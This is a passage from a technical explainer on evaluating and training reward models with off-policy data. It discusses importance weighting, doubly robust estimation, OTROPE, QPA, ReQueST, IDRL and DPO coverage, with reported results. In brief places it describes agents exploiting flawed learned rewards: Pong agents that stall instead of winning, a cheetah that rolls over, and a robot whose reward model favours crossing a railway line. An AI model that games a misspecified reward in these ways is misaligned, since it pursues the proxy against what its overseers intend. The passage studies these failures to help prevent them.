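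Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample above 80%. They expected this to work, but the reweighted scores put only 47% of pairs of set-ups in the right order, when chance would give 50%. They attribute the failure to poor coverage, since smoothing spreads the weight more evenly over the replies in the pool but can't add missing ones. To measure coverage, they set a cutoff for how typical a text is of a given set-up, chosen so that 90% of the set-up's own replies pass. For the three set-ups that really differed, only 19% to 49% of the stored replies passed.

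Other ways to make the weights less extreme also change what the average measures. If the team in the three-kinds example caps every weight at 2 and rescales the weights to average 1, the estimate is 0.54 instead of 0.41. Another way is to take the geometric mean of the token ratios, which removes the effect of length. Shen and colleagues object that a short and a long text with the same ratios per token then get the same weight, though their true weights differ. Their own formula, W^c₁ × e^(c₂(1 − W)), shrinks large weights smoothly towards zero. This is sensible in training, where one odd reply could otherwise disrupt the model's learning. But they set c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 3 for replies that did better than average, and c₁ = 3 and c₂ = 2 for the rest, so a weight of 5 becomes about 0.0002 or 0.04. Using this formula to estimate a score would almost remove the false outputs, which the pool already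 has too few of.

Weights are much more stable when they cover a choice among few options. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) weighted only a health coach's choice of tool and style at each turn, not its wording. The researchers capped weights at 50, and at most 0.29% reached the cap. The pilot had 23 sessions, and the researchers don't claim an unbiased value for whole conversations. Still, a team can study whether the coach should look things up more often without knowing the probability of every sentence.

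### Predicting the missing ratings

Ratings cost far more than replies, so a team can collect fresh outputs from the deployed model and rate them with a *learned rating predictor*, often a language model acting as judge. The average prediction estimates the deployed model's score. This method needs no weights or probabilities, but its accuracy depends on how accurately the predictor rates the new outputs.

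Suppose the predictor scores correct and hedged outputs accurately but gives confident falsehoods 0.5 instead of 0.1. It then scores the deployed model at 0.24 + 0.12 + 0.25 = 0.61, which is 0.20 too high. The pool's human ratings can help because they show where the predictor is wrong.

*Prediction-powered inference* adds the predictor's average error on the pool:

estimate = average prediction on new outputs + average of (rating − prediction) on the pool

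False outputs are 10% of the pool and the error on each is −0.4, so the correction is −0.04 and the estimate is 0.57. This is better but still wrong, because false outputs are five times as common in deployment as in the pool. The method was designed for rated and unrated outputs that come from the same source. It is also right if the predictor's average error happens to be the same on the rated and unrated outputs.

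*Doubly robust estimation* multiplies each error by the importance weight before averaging. The correction becomes 5 × (−0.04) = −0.20, and the estimate is 0.41. The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is right on average if either the weights or the predictor is correct. Correct weights let the correction remove the predictor's error. If the predictor is correct instead, its errors average zero for every kind of output, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If the pool contains no false outputs, though, there is nothing to base a correction on, and the estimate stays at 0.61.

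On long texts, the weights are poor enough to remove most of the benefit. Landesberg and Narayan used a cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, and adjusted its scores to match a sample of GPT-5's scores on the stored replies. On fresh replies, the adjusted judge, which also took account of reply length, ordered 94.4% of pairs of set-ups correctly. Their best doubly robust method ordered 94.1% correctly. Four of the ten pairs include the deliberately unhelpful set-up and are easy to order, which raises both figures, but reweighting alone did no better than chance on the same ten pairs.

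The adjustment has to work for the new replies as well as the old ones. To check this, Landesberg and Narayan suggest getting trusted labels for about 50 to 200 of the new set-up's replies and testing whether the average error is zero. The copy, the changed prompt and the larger model passed. The unhelpful set-up failed, with scores 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. The trusted labels are a small rated set of the new model's outputs, so the check requires collecting some of the data that the pool lacked. The experiment shows that a cheap model can stand in for an expensive one, but not how well either would match people.

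### Weights from similarity in meaning

Reweighting by exact text treats two replies that say the same thing in different words as unrelated. The method that Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, propose compares meanings instead. It works like this:

1. Software turns each prompt with its reply into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings end up close together.
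2. A program looks for weights on the rated replies that make them match the new model's replies as closely as possible. It measures the mismatch by *optimal transport*, which is the least total distance needed to move one cloud of points onto another.
3. The estimate is the average prediction on the new replies plus the weighted average of the predictor's errors on the rated ones.

In the second step, the weights are unconstrained, so the plan that minimizes total distance matches each new reply to its nearest rated reply. A rated reply's weight is then the share of new replies that are nearest to it, although the program adds a smoothing term that shifts the weights somewhat. This calculation doesn't require either model's probabilities.

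The overlap condition is weaker here, because the rated replies have to cover only the meanings of the new ones, not their exact wording. But the method also assumes that the predictor makes similar errors on replies with similar embeddings, which is doubtful for the errors that matter most in some uses. For example, two replies about a rental deposit may have nearly the same embedding even though one gives the true deadline of 30 days and the other an invented 60. The predictor could be right about the first reply and badly wrong about the second.

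Xiang and colleagues tested the method on stored comparisons from RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena. They picked one source or group of sources as the target and hid its labels, then estimated its win rate from labelled comparisons of other models. The predictor was a majority vote of five small language models. The table gives the true win rates and the average absolute errors over ten repetitions:

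| Target | Source of the rated replies | True win rate | Reweighting alone | Doubly robust | Prediction-powered | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.843 | 0.273 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.088 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers | the same three | 0.870 | 0.263 | 0.123 | 0.097 | 0.066 |
| GPT-4 | Koala-13B | 0.755 | 0.414 | 0.130 | 0.124 | 0.029 |
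| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Koala-13B | 0.607 | 0.272 | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.013 |

OTROPE has the smallest error in every row. It also beat DeepSeek-V3.1, a far larger model, which had errors of 0.15 to 0.23 when it judged the replies on its own. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo faced the same four opponents (RWKV-4-Raven-14B, Alpaca-13B, StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B and Vicuna-13B), and their true win rates are 0.148 apart, so errors as small as OTROPE's would leave them in the right order. This is a good result because OTROPE used labels only for Koala-13B, a much weaker model.

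The numbers for Claude are less convincing. An error of 0.088 is too large to separate two good models a few points apart, and its standard deviation over the repetitions was 0.083. The repetitions also aren't very independent, since each drew 1,400 of the 1,408 available comparisons. The two Claude rows can't be compared because the opponents differ. The Claude-only target faced six open models from the Llama, Tulu, Mistral and Qwen families, plus GPT-4o and human writers, while the mixed target faced all of these and Claude. The "true" win rate is true only of the stored replies, because Xiang and colleagues calculated it from the replies selected for RewardBench 2.

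The choice of embedding can matter more than the paper's summary suggests. When simple word counts replaced the original embeddings, the error for GPT-4 under majority voting rose from 0.029 to 0.114, slightly worse than the doubly robust estimate's 0.105. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the error fell to 0.007. In simulations that varied the distance between the target and the rated data, OTROPE beat the alternatives at every distance, but its error grew steadily as the distance increased. At the largest distance, the true score was about 11.5 and OTROPE missed it by 6.2 on average, while plain reweighting gave an estimate of practically zero. Matching by meaning makes better use of the overlap between the target and the rated data, but it still requires some overlap.

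### Retraining a reward model on reweighted comparisons

The same identity applies to training a reward model on comparisons from a policy that has since changed. Ackermann and colleagues show that more comparisons from the old policy don't solve the mismatch. If the reward model can't reproduce human preferences perfectly, training pushes its errors to where comparisons are rare. With unlimited comparisons, it becomes the best fit for the old policy's replies, which in general isn't the best fit for the new policy's.

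The proposed remedy, off-policy corrected reward modelling, multiplies the loss for each old comparison by a weight and retrains the reward model, without collecting new labels. To get the weight, the method divides the new policy's probability of each reply by the old policy's, then multiplies the ratios for the two replies. It assumes that the rater's chance of choosing the winner depends only on the prompt and the two replies shown, so that chance cancels out of the weight. The full procedure alternates between training the policy against the current reward model and retraining the reward model on the reweighted old comparisons. After each round, the penalty that limits the policy's drift is measured from the latest policy instead of the original one.

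A language model gives every possible text a probability above zero unless its sampling settings cut off unlikely words, so any two models without such cutoffs formally meet the overlap condition. In practice, a reply with a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰ won't turn up in a set of 100,000 comparisons. Using pairs also squares the loss of precision. In the three-kinds example, a pair of false outputs has a weight of 5 × 5 = 25, and 1,000 comparisons give only as much precision as about 130 unweighted ones.

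So in their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues flatten the weights by raising them to the power 0.001 and mixing some of the new policy's probability into the denominator. The exponent alone turns a weight of a million into 1.014. The reward model therefore trains on something very close to the original, unweighted comparisons, and most of the bias that the weights were meant to remove comes back.

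The procedure improved results. On the Reddit summarization task, Pythia 1B's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary RLHF and 73.6% after three rounds of the corrected version, averaged over three runs. Qwen 2.5 1.5B's win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6%. On a chatbot task, both models gained about three points. A larger reward model, not people, judged the outputs in these tests, and it had also labelled the training comparisons. When GPT-4.1 nano did both the judging and the labelling, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

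It is unclear how much of this is due to the weights. In a single-run comparison, ordinary RLHF reached 59.6%. Measuring the drift penalty from the latest policy, while keeping the original reward model, raised that to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three, so most of the improvement came from the change to the penalty. Flattening the weights less didn't help either. An exponent of 0.03 gave 72.2%, compared with 74.3% for 0.001. A run that retrained the reward model with every weight set to 1 would separate the effect of the weights from the effect of retraining.

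The method also requires the old policy's probability for every reply in the set. A team has these probabilities if it drew all its comparisons from one fine-tuned model, but they don't exist for the human-written summaries in OpenAI's earlier summarization set.

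## Why can comparisons outside an agent's current behaviour teach a reward model little?

When a policy's behaviour has changed since raters' comparisons were collected, one way to correct the reward model is to reweight the old comparisons, as Ackermann and colleagues do. The more obvious way is to keep asking raters about the policy's current behaviour. The first evidence for this came from video games and simulated robots, as do the cleanest experiments still.

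Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without giving them the score. As the agent acted and learned to raise the reward model's score, a program picked pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour for a rater to compare, and the reward model trained on the rater's answers. Because the clips came from the agent's own play, the comparisons changed as its behaviour changed.

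In the games, the first 500 of 5,500 comparisons showed an untrained agent. The labelling rate then fell steadily, to half its initial level after 5 million frames and a tenth after 45 million. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that old clips would not outweigh new ones.

To test whether later comparisons were needed, the team ran a version that collected every comparison at the start of training. A program with access to the true score supplied the labels (700 for each robotics task and about 5,000 for each game), so rater error can't explain the result.

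The agents did badly. In Pong, where a player scores by getting the ball past the opponent's paddle, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. They played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

Christiano and colleagues explain that the situations an agent gets into change during training, so a reward model trained only on early clips captures just part of the true reward. In Pong, for example, an untrained player misses most balls, so its clips presumably show many lost points and very few won ones. Comparing these clips teaches the reward model that losing a point is bad, but almost nothing about the value of winning one. Once the agent can return every ball, it avoids everything the reward model penalizes and has no reason to try to win points.

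The team concludes that "human feedback needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically", which is a broad conclusion from an extreme test. Clips of a player that can't yet hit the ball are about the least useful data for training a good player. A language model, by contrast, is already fluent when its raters start work.

### Informative questions that barely beat random ones

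To make the most of scarce labels, Christiano and colleagues asked raters about the clips on which several reward models disagreed most. In some tasks, this produced worse agents than asking about clips chosen at random. Hu and colleagues cite two later studies in which elaborate selection rules beat random choice only slightly.

They blame *query-policy misalignment*, their term for selecting clips that show behaviour the current agent is unlikely to engage in. In their example, a robot named Bob is trying to pick up blocks. The program asks the overseer whatever question would most improve the reward model, and the overseer answers that Bob shouldn't harm humans, which doesn't help Bob learn to pick up blocks.

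A small navigation experiment shows the problem. An agent on a flat square starts at (1, 1) and has to reach (10, 10), moving up to one unit along each axis per step, so the quickest route takes nine steps. The true reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal. The overseer compares only eight pairs of five-step stretches in the whole run.

Hu and colleagues trained this agent with PEBBLE, a popular method from 2021, and varied how the program chose the stretches: at random from the agent's stored experience, by disagreement, or from the agent's most recent behaviour. The first comparison was random in every case. The team plotted the stretches chosen for later comparisons over the region that the current agent visited. Those chosen at random or by disagreement typically fell outside it.

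The agent that got questions about its recent behaviour learned much faster. Its reward model penalized detours more strictly than the true reward did, which happened to be more useful for reaching the goal. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because with only eight questions, each wasted one makes a large difference.

### The remedy: asking about recent behaviour

PEBBLE agents learn from a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience that they go over many times. Hu and colleagues' method, called QPA (for query-policy alignment), changes how PEBBLE uses this store:

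1. The program picks pairs at random from the latest trajectories, which are complete attempts at the task. For most tasks it keeps only the last 10, where PEBBLE's own setting is 100.
2. When the agent updates its estimates of how much reward will follow from each action, it takes half of the experience from those latest trajectories and half from the whole buffer. The team calls this hybrid experience replay.
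3. The program cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs with the same label, to get more training out of each answer.

QPA's advantage can depend on how many recent trajectories it stores. With 50, it lost that advantage on one of the running tasks, presumably because the older trajectories came from an agent that behaved differently. The team suspects that a very small store has the opposite problem, since the overseer would see little difference between two segments of nearly the same behaviour.

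An appendix to the paper gives a bound that explains why accuracy near the agent's current behaviour might be enough:

average error of the agent's value estimates ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

A value estimate is the agent's prediction of the total reward to come. All the averages run over the situations and actions in the current policy's visitation distribution. The terms are:

- **ε** is the average gap between the learned reward and the true one.
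- **γ** is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. An error of ε at every step adds up to ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which equals ε / (1 − γ).
- **α** is the average error the agent makes in working out values from the learned reward, since it can only approximate them.

Questions about recent behaviour are meant to shrink ε, and hybrid replay is meant to shrink α. The experiments used γ = 0.99, so a reward error of 0.01 per step allows a value error of up to 1. The bound doesn't include the reward model's error in places where the agent never goes.

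Hu and colleagues offer the bound as intuition, and it has gaps. The proof assumes that the mix of situations is the same one step later as it is now, which holds only for an agent that has settled into a steady pattern. The bound also covers only the value of what the agent already does. To improve, an agent has to judge actions it rarely takes, and these hardly count in an average over its current behaviour.

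### How much the remedy helped

The main tests covered six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies walk, run or stand, and three from MetaWorld, in which a robot arm opens or unlocks something. The rivals were PEBBLE and SURF, a later method that adds the reward model's own confident guesses as extra labels. Both chose their questions by disagreement, and every method got the same number of comparisons. These are the averages at the end of training, over five runs, with an agent trained on the true reward for reference:

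| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, run | 100 | 234 | 400 | 468 | 832 |
| Cheetah, run | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walk | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Quadruped, run | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, stand | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Unlock door | 2,000 | 74% | 51% | 80% | 100% |
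| Open drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
| Open door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

QPA outperforms both other methods on all nine tasks, but the evidence is stronger for some tasks than for others. On the walking task, it leads PEBBLE by 414 points, with standard deviations of 133 and 163, which is convincing even with five runs. On the three arm tasks, the lead is 5 to 7 percentage points and most of the standard deviations are around 40, so five runs can't establish a difference that small.

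QPA needed fewer labels than PEBBLE on the walking task, scoring 672 with 60 comparisons while PEBBLE scored 571 with 150. But comparing the agent's current behaviour doesn't make up for having far too few comparisons. When the team halved the budget for the humanoid task to 5,000 comparisons, QPA scored only 79 and PEBBLE 28.

QPA differs from PEBBLE in all three of the ways listed above, so the table doesn't show how much the choice of questions contributed. In a separate experiment on both walker tasks and the cheetah, the team added only the questions about recent behaviour to PEBBLE, and the agents improved considerably. The team also calculated how probable the actions in the queried stretches were under the current policy. They were improbable with PEBBLE's usual selection and far more probable after the change, which is direct evidence that the misalignment exists outside the toy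 example.

Hu and colleagues then drew 20% or 50% of the questions from the entire buffer and the rest from recent behaviour, and performance on the locomotion tasks declined. Their explanation is that searching the whole buffer finds high-reward behaviour only by chance.

This result is limited because the buffer contains only the agent's own past behaviour, which is typically worse than its current behaviour. The test is good evidence that labelling old attempts is wasteful, but it didn't include clips of a better agent or a skilled human, which would also lie outside the agent's current behaviour.

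### Who answered the questions

In the main experiments, a script answered the comparisons by adding up the true reward over each stretch of behaviour and always chose the higher total. This makes the runs easy to carry out and repeat, but a script doesn't tire or make mistakes as people do, and it can rank two stretches however similar they are. Stretches of recent behaviour tend to resemble each other, so people may find QPA's questions harder than PEBBLE's, a difficulty that experiments with scripted answers can't measure.

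The team ran one test with human answers, on the cheetah task. Two people gave 100 preferences and could skip pairs they found too hard to judge. QPA again did better than PEBBLE. This is a useful check but limited evidence, because it covered one task and used only two raters, both from the research team.

The human answers also showed a fault in the script. The script ranked a cheetah that was lying down above one that was standing still, because the one lying down was sliding forward. People would normally choose the standing one. Agents trained on the script's answers sometimes rolled over, while those trained on human answers moved more naturally.

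### What "uninformative" means here

A comparison can correct a large error in the reward model and still be uninformative for the agent if the error concerns behaviour the agent doesn't produce.

Suppose an agent visits 5% of all possible situations, and the reward model has an average error of 0.5 everywhere. One batch of comparisons cuts the error to 0.1 in a different 20% of situations. This lowers the overall error by 0.08, but the error in the situations the agent visits, ε, stays at 0.5. Another batch cuts ε to 0.1, which lowers the overall error by only 0.02. A team that picks comparisons to reduce overall error would choose the first batch, even though only the second helps the agent.

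This example assumes that corrections stay where they are made, and in a neural network they spread. After one small training step on one comparison, the score of some output z changes by roughly

η × (1 − P) × [k(z, winner) − k(z, loser)]

Here η is the step size, and P is the probability the reward model had given to the rater's choice. k(z, y) measures how much an adjustment that raises the score of y also raises the score of z. Selecting by disagreement favours comparisons where 1 − P may be large, but does not take k into account.

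If a reward model stored a separate number for every situation, k would be zero for every situation outside the comparison. But a network shares its parameters across inputs, so a comparison far from the agent's current behaviour can still teach it something about that behaviour. How much it teaches depends on how the network generalizes, which we have to find out by experiment.

Hu and colleagues' claim is about learning. An off-policy set can still be valid for evaluation if the ratings are sound and evaluators can relate the set to the deployed model, for instance through overlap and importance weights. If the reward model already gives the rater's choice a probability P of 0.99, the comparison has almost no effect in training, because 1 − P is 0.01, but it counts in a test like any other.

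Bob's question about harming humans is another such case. It may be wasted while he is learning to grasp blocks, but anyone deciding whether to let him work near people would want to know how his reward model scores harm.

### Does it hold for language models?

The usual RLHF procedure for language models resembles the version of the 2017 experiment that failed, because the comparisons stop before the policy starts to change. It works far better than that version did in Pong, probably because the policy starts out competent and a penalty keeps it near its starting point. The reward model is also a pretrained language model, which probably helps because what it learns from one text is more likely to carry over to others.

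In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic periodically gathered fresh human feedback and updated their reward models with it. Meta also collected preferences in repeated rounds for its Llama 2 chat models, released in 2023. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls repeated collection the standard remedy for overoptimization, but a costly and slow one. In the 2017 experiments, 5,000 labels took about five hours and would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, but comparing two pages of medical advice takes much longer than comparing two clips of Pong.

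Zhang and colleagues also tested directly whether it matters whose replies the comparisons contain. For 5,000 medical questions, they drew pairs of replies either from Qwen3-8B-Base, the model they were about to train, or from Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 picked the better reply in each pair. They trained one reward model on each set and a third on both, then used each to train the Qwen model. GPT-4.1 judged the results against Qwen3-8B, a more capable version of the same model, and HealthBench scored them against criteria written by experts:

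| Replies in the reward model's training set | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini's | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Comparisons of the Qwen model's own replies worked better than comparisons of Gemini's, even though Gemini's replies were better. This is probably because a reward model trained only on pairs of good answers learns little about the mistakes the Qwen model makes. Before this training, the Qwen model had a win rate of 10.8% and a HealthBench score of 0.172. The Gemini comparisons still produced about 73% of the improvement in win rate that the model's own replies did, and about 82% of the improvement on HealthBench.

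The last row is harder to interpret. Adding Gemini's replies raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned superficial features that the judge prefers, which is plausible because GPT-4.1 both labelled the comparisons and judged the results. But the combined set was also twice as large, and without a run on 10,000 comparisons of the model's own replies, we can't tell what effect doubling the data would have had on its own.

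The experiment covers one field and doesn't report how much results vary across repeated training runs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other teams have trained good reward models on off-policy replies, using up to 20 million samples. They attribute the problem to inefficiency, which matters most in specialized fields where that much data is hard to find.

Qwen's own replies came from the model before reinforcement learning began, so even they were strictly off-policy after the first update. The experiment compares a model's own starting point with a stronger model from another family. It doesn't test whether comparisons become less useful as training proceeds, which was the issue in Pong.

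Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, report a result in the same direction for a different kind of scorer. Their reward model, or judge, is a language model that reasons in writing before it compares several answers. They first train it on judgments that a program can verify, then use its judgments to train a policy. In their experiments, training the judge on-policy beat training it off-policy. On-policy training also beat only prompting a judge, even the larger GPT-OSS-120B, but that could be due to the training itself rather than to whose answers the judge trained on.

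The closest thing to a test of staleness comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*. Their method updates the reward model while the policy trains, without any new labels from people or from another model:

1. The current policy writes several replies to a prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. An added part of the reward model predicts the average score for that prompt. Replies clearly above the prediction count as good, and those clearly below it count as bad.
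3. Training pushes the scores of the two groups further apart.
4. The policy trains on the updated scores, and the cycle repeats with its new replies.

Wang and colleagues started from a reward model with 3 billion parameters and tried two policies, with 3 and 4 billion. The table gives the reward model's average static accuracy on six benchmarks, in percent:

| Further training of the reward model | 3B policy | 4B policy |
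|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| More fixed comparisons | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Replies from a frozen policy | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| Replies from the policy as it trains | 76.7 | 77.3 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of letting the policy change, which adds only 0.3 points with one policy and 0.8 with the other. Using a different reinforcement learning algorithm with the 4B policy lowered the average from 77.3 to as little as 76.5, so this incidental choice made as much difference as fresh replies did. All six benchmarks are also fixed sets of other models' outputs, so they don't measure whether the reward model improved most on the replies of the policy it was scoring.

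The improved reward model produced better policies. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, a new 4B policy trained with it won 54.2% of comparisons against GPT-5.2 after a correction for length, up from 51.7% with the original reward model. The 3B policy rose from 16.3% to 20.2%. These numbers deserve some suspicion because the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, rated a 4B model as a match for GPT-5.2. The team also did not train a policy with the reward model that had received more fixed comparisons, so the gain could come partly from extra training of any kind.

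The method also has a built-in limit, because the reward model's own scores determine which replies count as good. If the reward model gives an above-average score to a letter that cites an invented statute, training will push that score higher. Unlike Christiano's agents and QPA, this method adds new behaviour without new judgments.

Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, which paired the highest- and lowest-scoring fresh replies to each prompt and trained the reward model to prefer the higher one. This barely changed the model's average accuracy, which was 76.0 with one policy and 76.1 with the other. They attribute the result to pairs in which both replies are right or both are wrong. These pairs sometimes occur, and a reward model that has to separate them anyway learns differences in layout and phrasing.

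## When are comparisons from outside the current behaviour worth having?

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a warehouse by road in ten minutes, or in four by a shortcut across a railway line. So far it has always taken the road. Raters compare recordings of its trips and choose the quicker ones, and a reward model with two adjustable numbers learns from their choices:

reward = −a × minutes − b × crossings of the line

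None of the recorded trips crosses the line, so b doesn't affect any of the comparisons, and every value of b fits the raters' choices equally well. If b starts at zero, training leaves it there. With a = 0.5, the road has a reward of −5 and the shortcut −2, so the reward model predicts a 95% chance that a rater would prefer the shortcut, even though no rater has compared the two. Another thousand comparisons of road trips would give a more precise estimate of a but leave b at zero.

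Now someone shows a rater one trip by road and one across the line, and the rater picks the road. If the choice reflects the true rewards, b must be greater than 6a, because the crossing has to cost more than the six minutes it saves. That settles which route the robot should take. (It doesn't settle whether a crossing that saved an hour would be worth it, and since raters make mistakes, a careful team would ask several.)

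A robot that kept learning from fresh comparisons would probably learn to avoid the shortcut too. Its reward model rates the shortcut highest, so the robot would cross the railway line, and raters would then see the crossing and object. In a simulator this means one bad episode, but on a real railway it could do much more harm. Hu and colleagues use their idea of query-policy misalignment to argue for asking only about recent behaviour, and their case is therefore strongest where trying things out does little harm.

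### Asking about behaviour that hasn't happened

Someone has to think of the shortcut before the robot takes it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, automate this with a method called ReQueST, which invents behaviour and asks a user about it:

1. An agent moves around at random, and a program fits a generative model to the recordings. This model estimates how probable a stretch of behaviour is, and can also produce stretches that never took place.
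2. The program searches for the stretch τ with the highest value of J(τ) + λ log p(τ). Here J measures how useful the user's answer should be, p is the probability under the generative model, and λ sets how much realism counts.
3. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and an ensemble of four networks trains on the labels. (The team notes that comparisons could replace the labels.)
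4. When the user is satisfied with the reward model, an agent plans its actions to maximize the learned reward.

Each round uses four versions of J. The first looks for behaviour on which the networks disagree, and the second for behaviour unlike anything labelled so far. The third looks for high predicted reward, to catch behaviour that the reward model wrongly rates as good. The fourth looks for low predicted reward, which adds examples of unsafe behaviour. In the railway example, the search for high predicted reward would find the shortcut at once. The search for disagreement might miss it, since networks that all start with b near zero would agree.

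The clearest test was a navigation task on a square. In training the agent started in the lower left corner, and in the final test it started in the upper right, with a trap near its path to the goal. ReQueST's reward model recognized every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. The other methods used feedback only on behaviour an agent had shown in training. Their reward models recognized none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

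The experiment's design made this result almost certain. Reddy and colleagues, who call the set-up a sanity check, put the trap where a training agent rarely goes, wrote the rules of motion by hand, and let the program query any point on the map. When they tested the agents from the corner where training had begun, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse, so questions about invented behaviour can reduce performance when conditions stay the same.

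A car-racing game is better evidence, because ReQueST outperformed the other methods even though training and test conditions were the same. The other methods' clips were repetitive and seldom showed the car leaving the road. Dropping the search for low predicted reward hurt ReQueST most here, presumably because that search supplied examples of that. ReQueST also worked best when the invented clips had to be physically possible according to the generative model. Without that limit, it produced clips that people would have struggled to interpret.

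Simulated users with access to the true reward gave all the answers, so the experiments don't show how well people judge invented behaviour. The generative model also may not produce a railway if the recordings it was trained on contain nothing like one, and an agent that gathers those recordings by moving at random may itself run into the hazard. Reddy and colleagues suggest using recordings of careful experts or of past failures instead.

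### Asking only what could change the plan

A robot could do many things it has never done, and asking about most of them would waste a rater's time. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to choose which questions to ask. In their example, a robot has four moves in which to collect food for someone whose tastes are unknown. Only two routes could be the best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the choice between them depends on the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn all the rewards equally well asks about all four foods, while their method, IDRL, needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

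IDRL keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions. It draws several of these and trains a policy for each, which gives it a set of candidates that might turn out to be best. It then picks the two candidates, π₁ and π₂, whose difference in expected total reward is most uncertain:

G(π₁) − G(π₂)

Finally, it selects the question whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty about this difference. Suppose the four food rewards are independent and each has a variance of 1. The difference between the routes is the apple's reward minus the corn's, which has a variance of 2. Learning the cherry's reward exactly leaves that variance at 2, while learning the apple's lowers it to 1, and then learning the corn's lowers it to 0. For the delivery robot, the difference between road and shortcut is b − 6a, so comparing more road trips can reduce only the part of the uncertainty that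 comes from a.

In one set of tests, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. Every method chose its clips from the recordings of an exploratory policy that travelled the whole corridor, so none had to stay with current behaviour. The table gives the estimated shortfall against the best policy after 20 queries:

| Method of choosing clips | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
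|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most uncertain reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidates set once | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |

With the swimming robot, IDRL could choose clips from anywhere in the corridor. It first chose clips near the starting point, then moved further along as the learned policy began to move. The useful questions were therefore mostly about where the robot might soon go.

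Results on eight standard movement tasks were more mixed. With 1,400 comparisons, IDRL did better than random choice on average, but worse on a few tasks. Adding clips from the candidate policies to those from the current one mostly helped. IDRL is also slow, taking about 40 hours per corridor run where the other methods took two or three. Simulated experts again gave the answers. Lindner and colleagues warn that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward model for use in other environments. If a wall were removed and the robot could reach the pear, the reward model would have no information about pears.

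### What a fixed set of comparisons has to cover

Language model developers often have to use comparisons that somebody else collected. They can train on these directly with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO trains the model to increase the probability of the chosen reply in each pair relative to the rejected one, compared with a fixed reference model. The reference is usually the fine-tuned model that training starts from.

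The alternative in this debate is called online training, but "online" often has a weaker meaning here than it did in the robot experiments. It usually means ordinary RLHF on the same fixed comparisons, where the model generates new replies but no one collects new human judgments.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, ask what a fixed set must cover for each method to work. They assume that the reference model wrote the replies in the set. *Global coverage* requires that, for every possible policy π and every reply y to a prompt x,

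π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C

*Global coverage* is the overlap condition with a cap on the importance weights. *Local coverage* requires this only for policies within some KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, while local coverage is enough for online RLHF.

Suppose there are three possible replies, A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B half the time each and never gives C, and the best policy would give A 70% of the time and B 30%. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A to B, which is 7 to 3 for the best policy. A policy that gives A 35%, B 15% and C 50% has the same ratio and therefore exactly the same loss, although C may be terrible. The published proof assumes that DPO learns the rewards of A and B almost perfectly, and even then some probability can leak to C.

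In online RLHF, the policy's own samples would contain C, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model would apply to it. If the reward model's scores always lie between −R′ and R′ and the penalty has strength β, the KL divergence can't exceed 2R′/β, because staying at the reference model gets at least −R′ and no policy can get more than R′ before the penalty. This guarantee depends on bounded scores, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model with unbounded scores could lead online RLHF to C as well.

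For both methods, the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's replies. For language models, C is rarely infinite, but it can be so large that the bound is of little use. Even the local version of C can grow exponentially with the permitted KL divergence.

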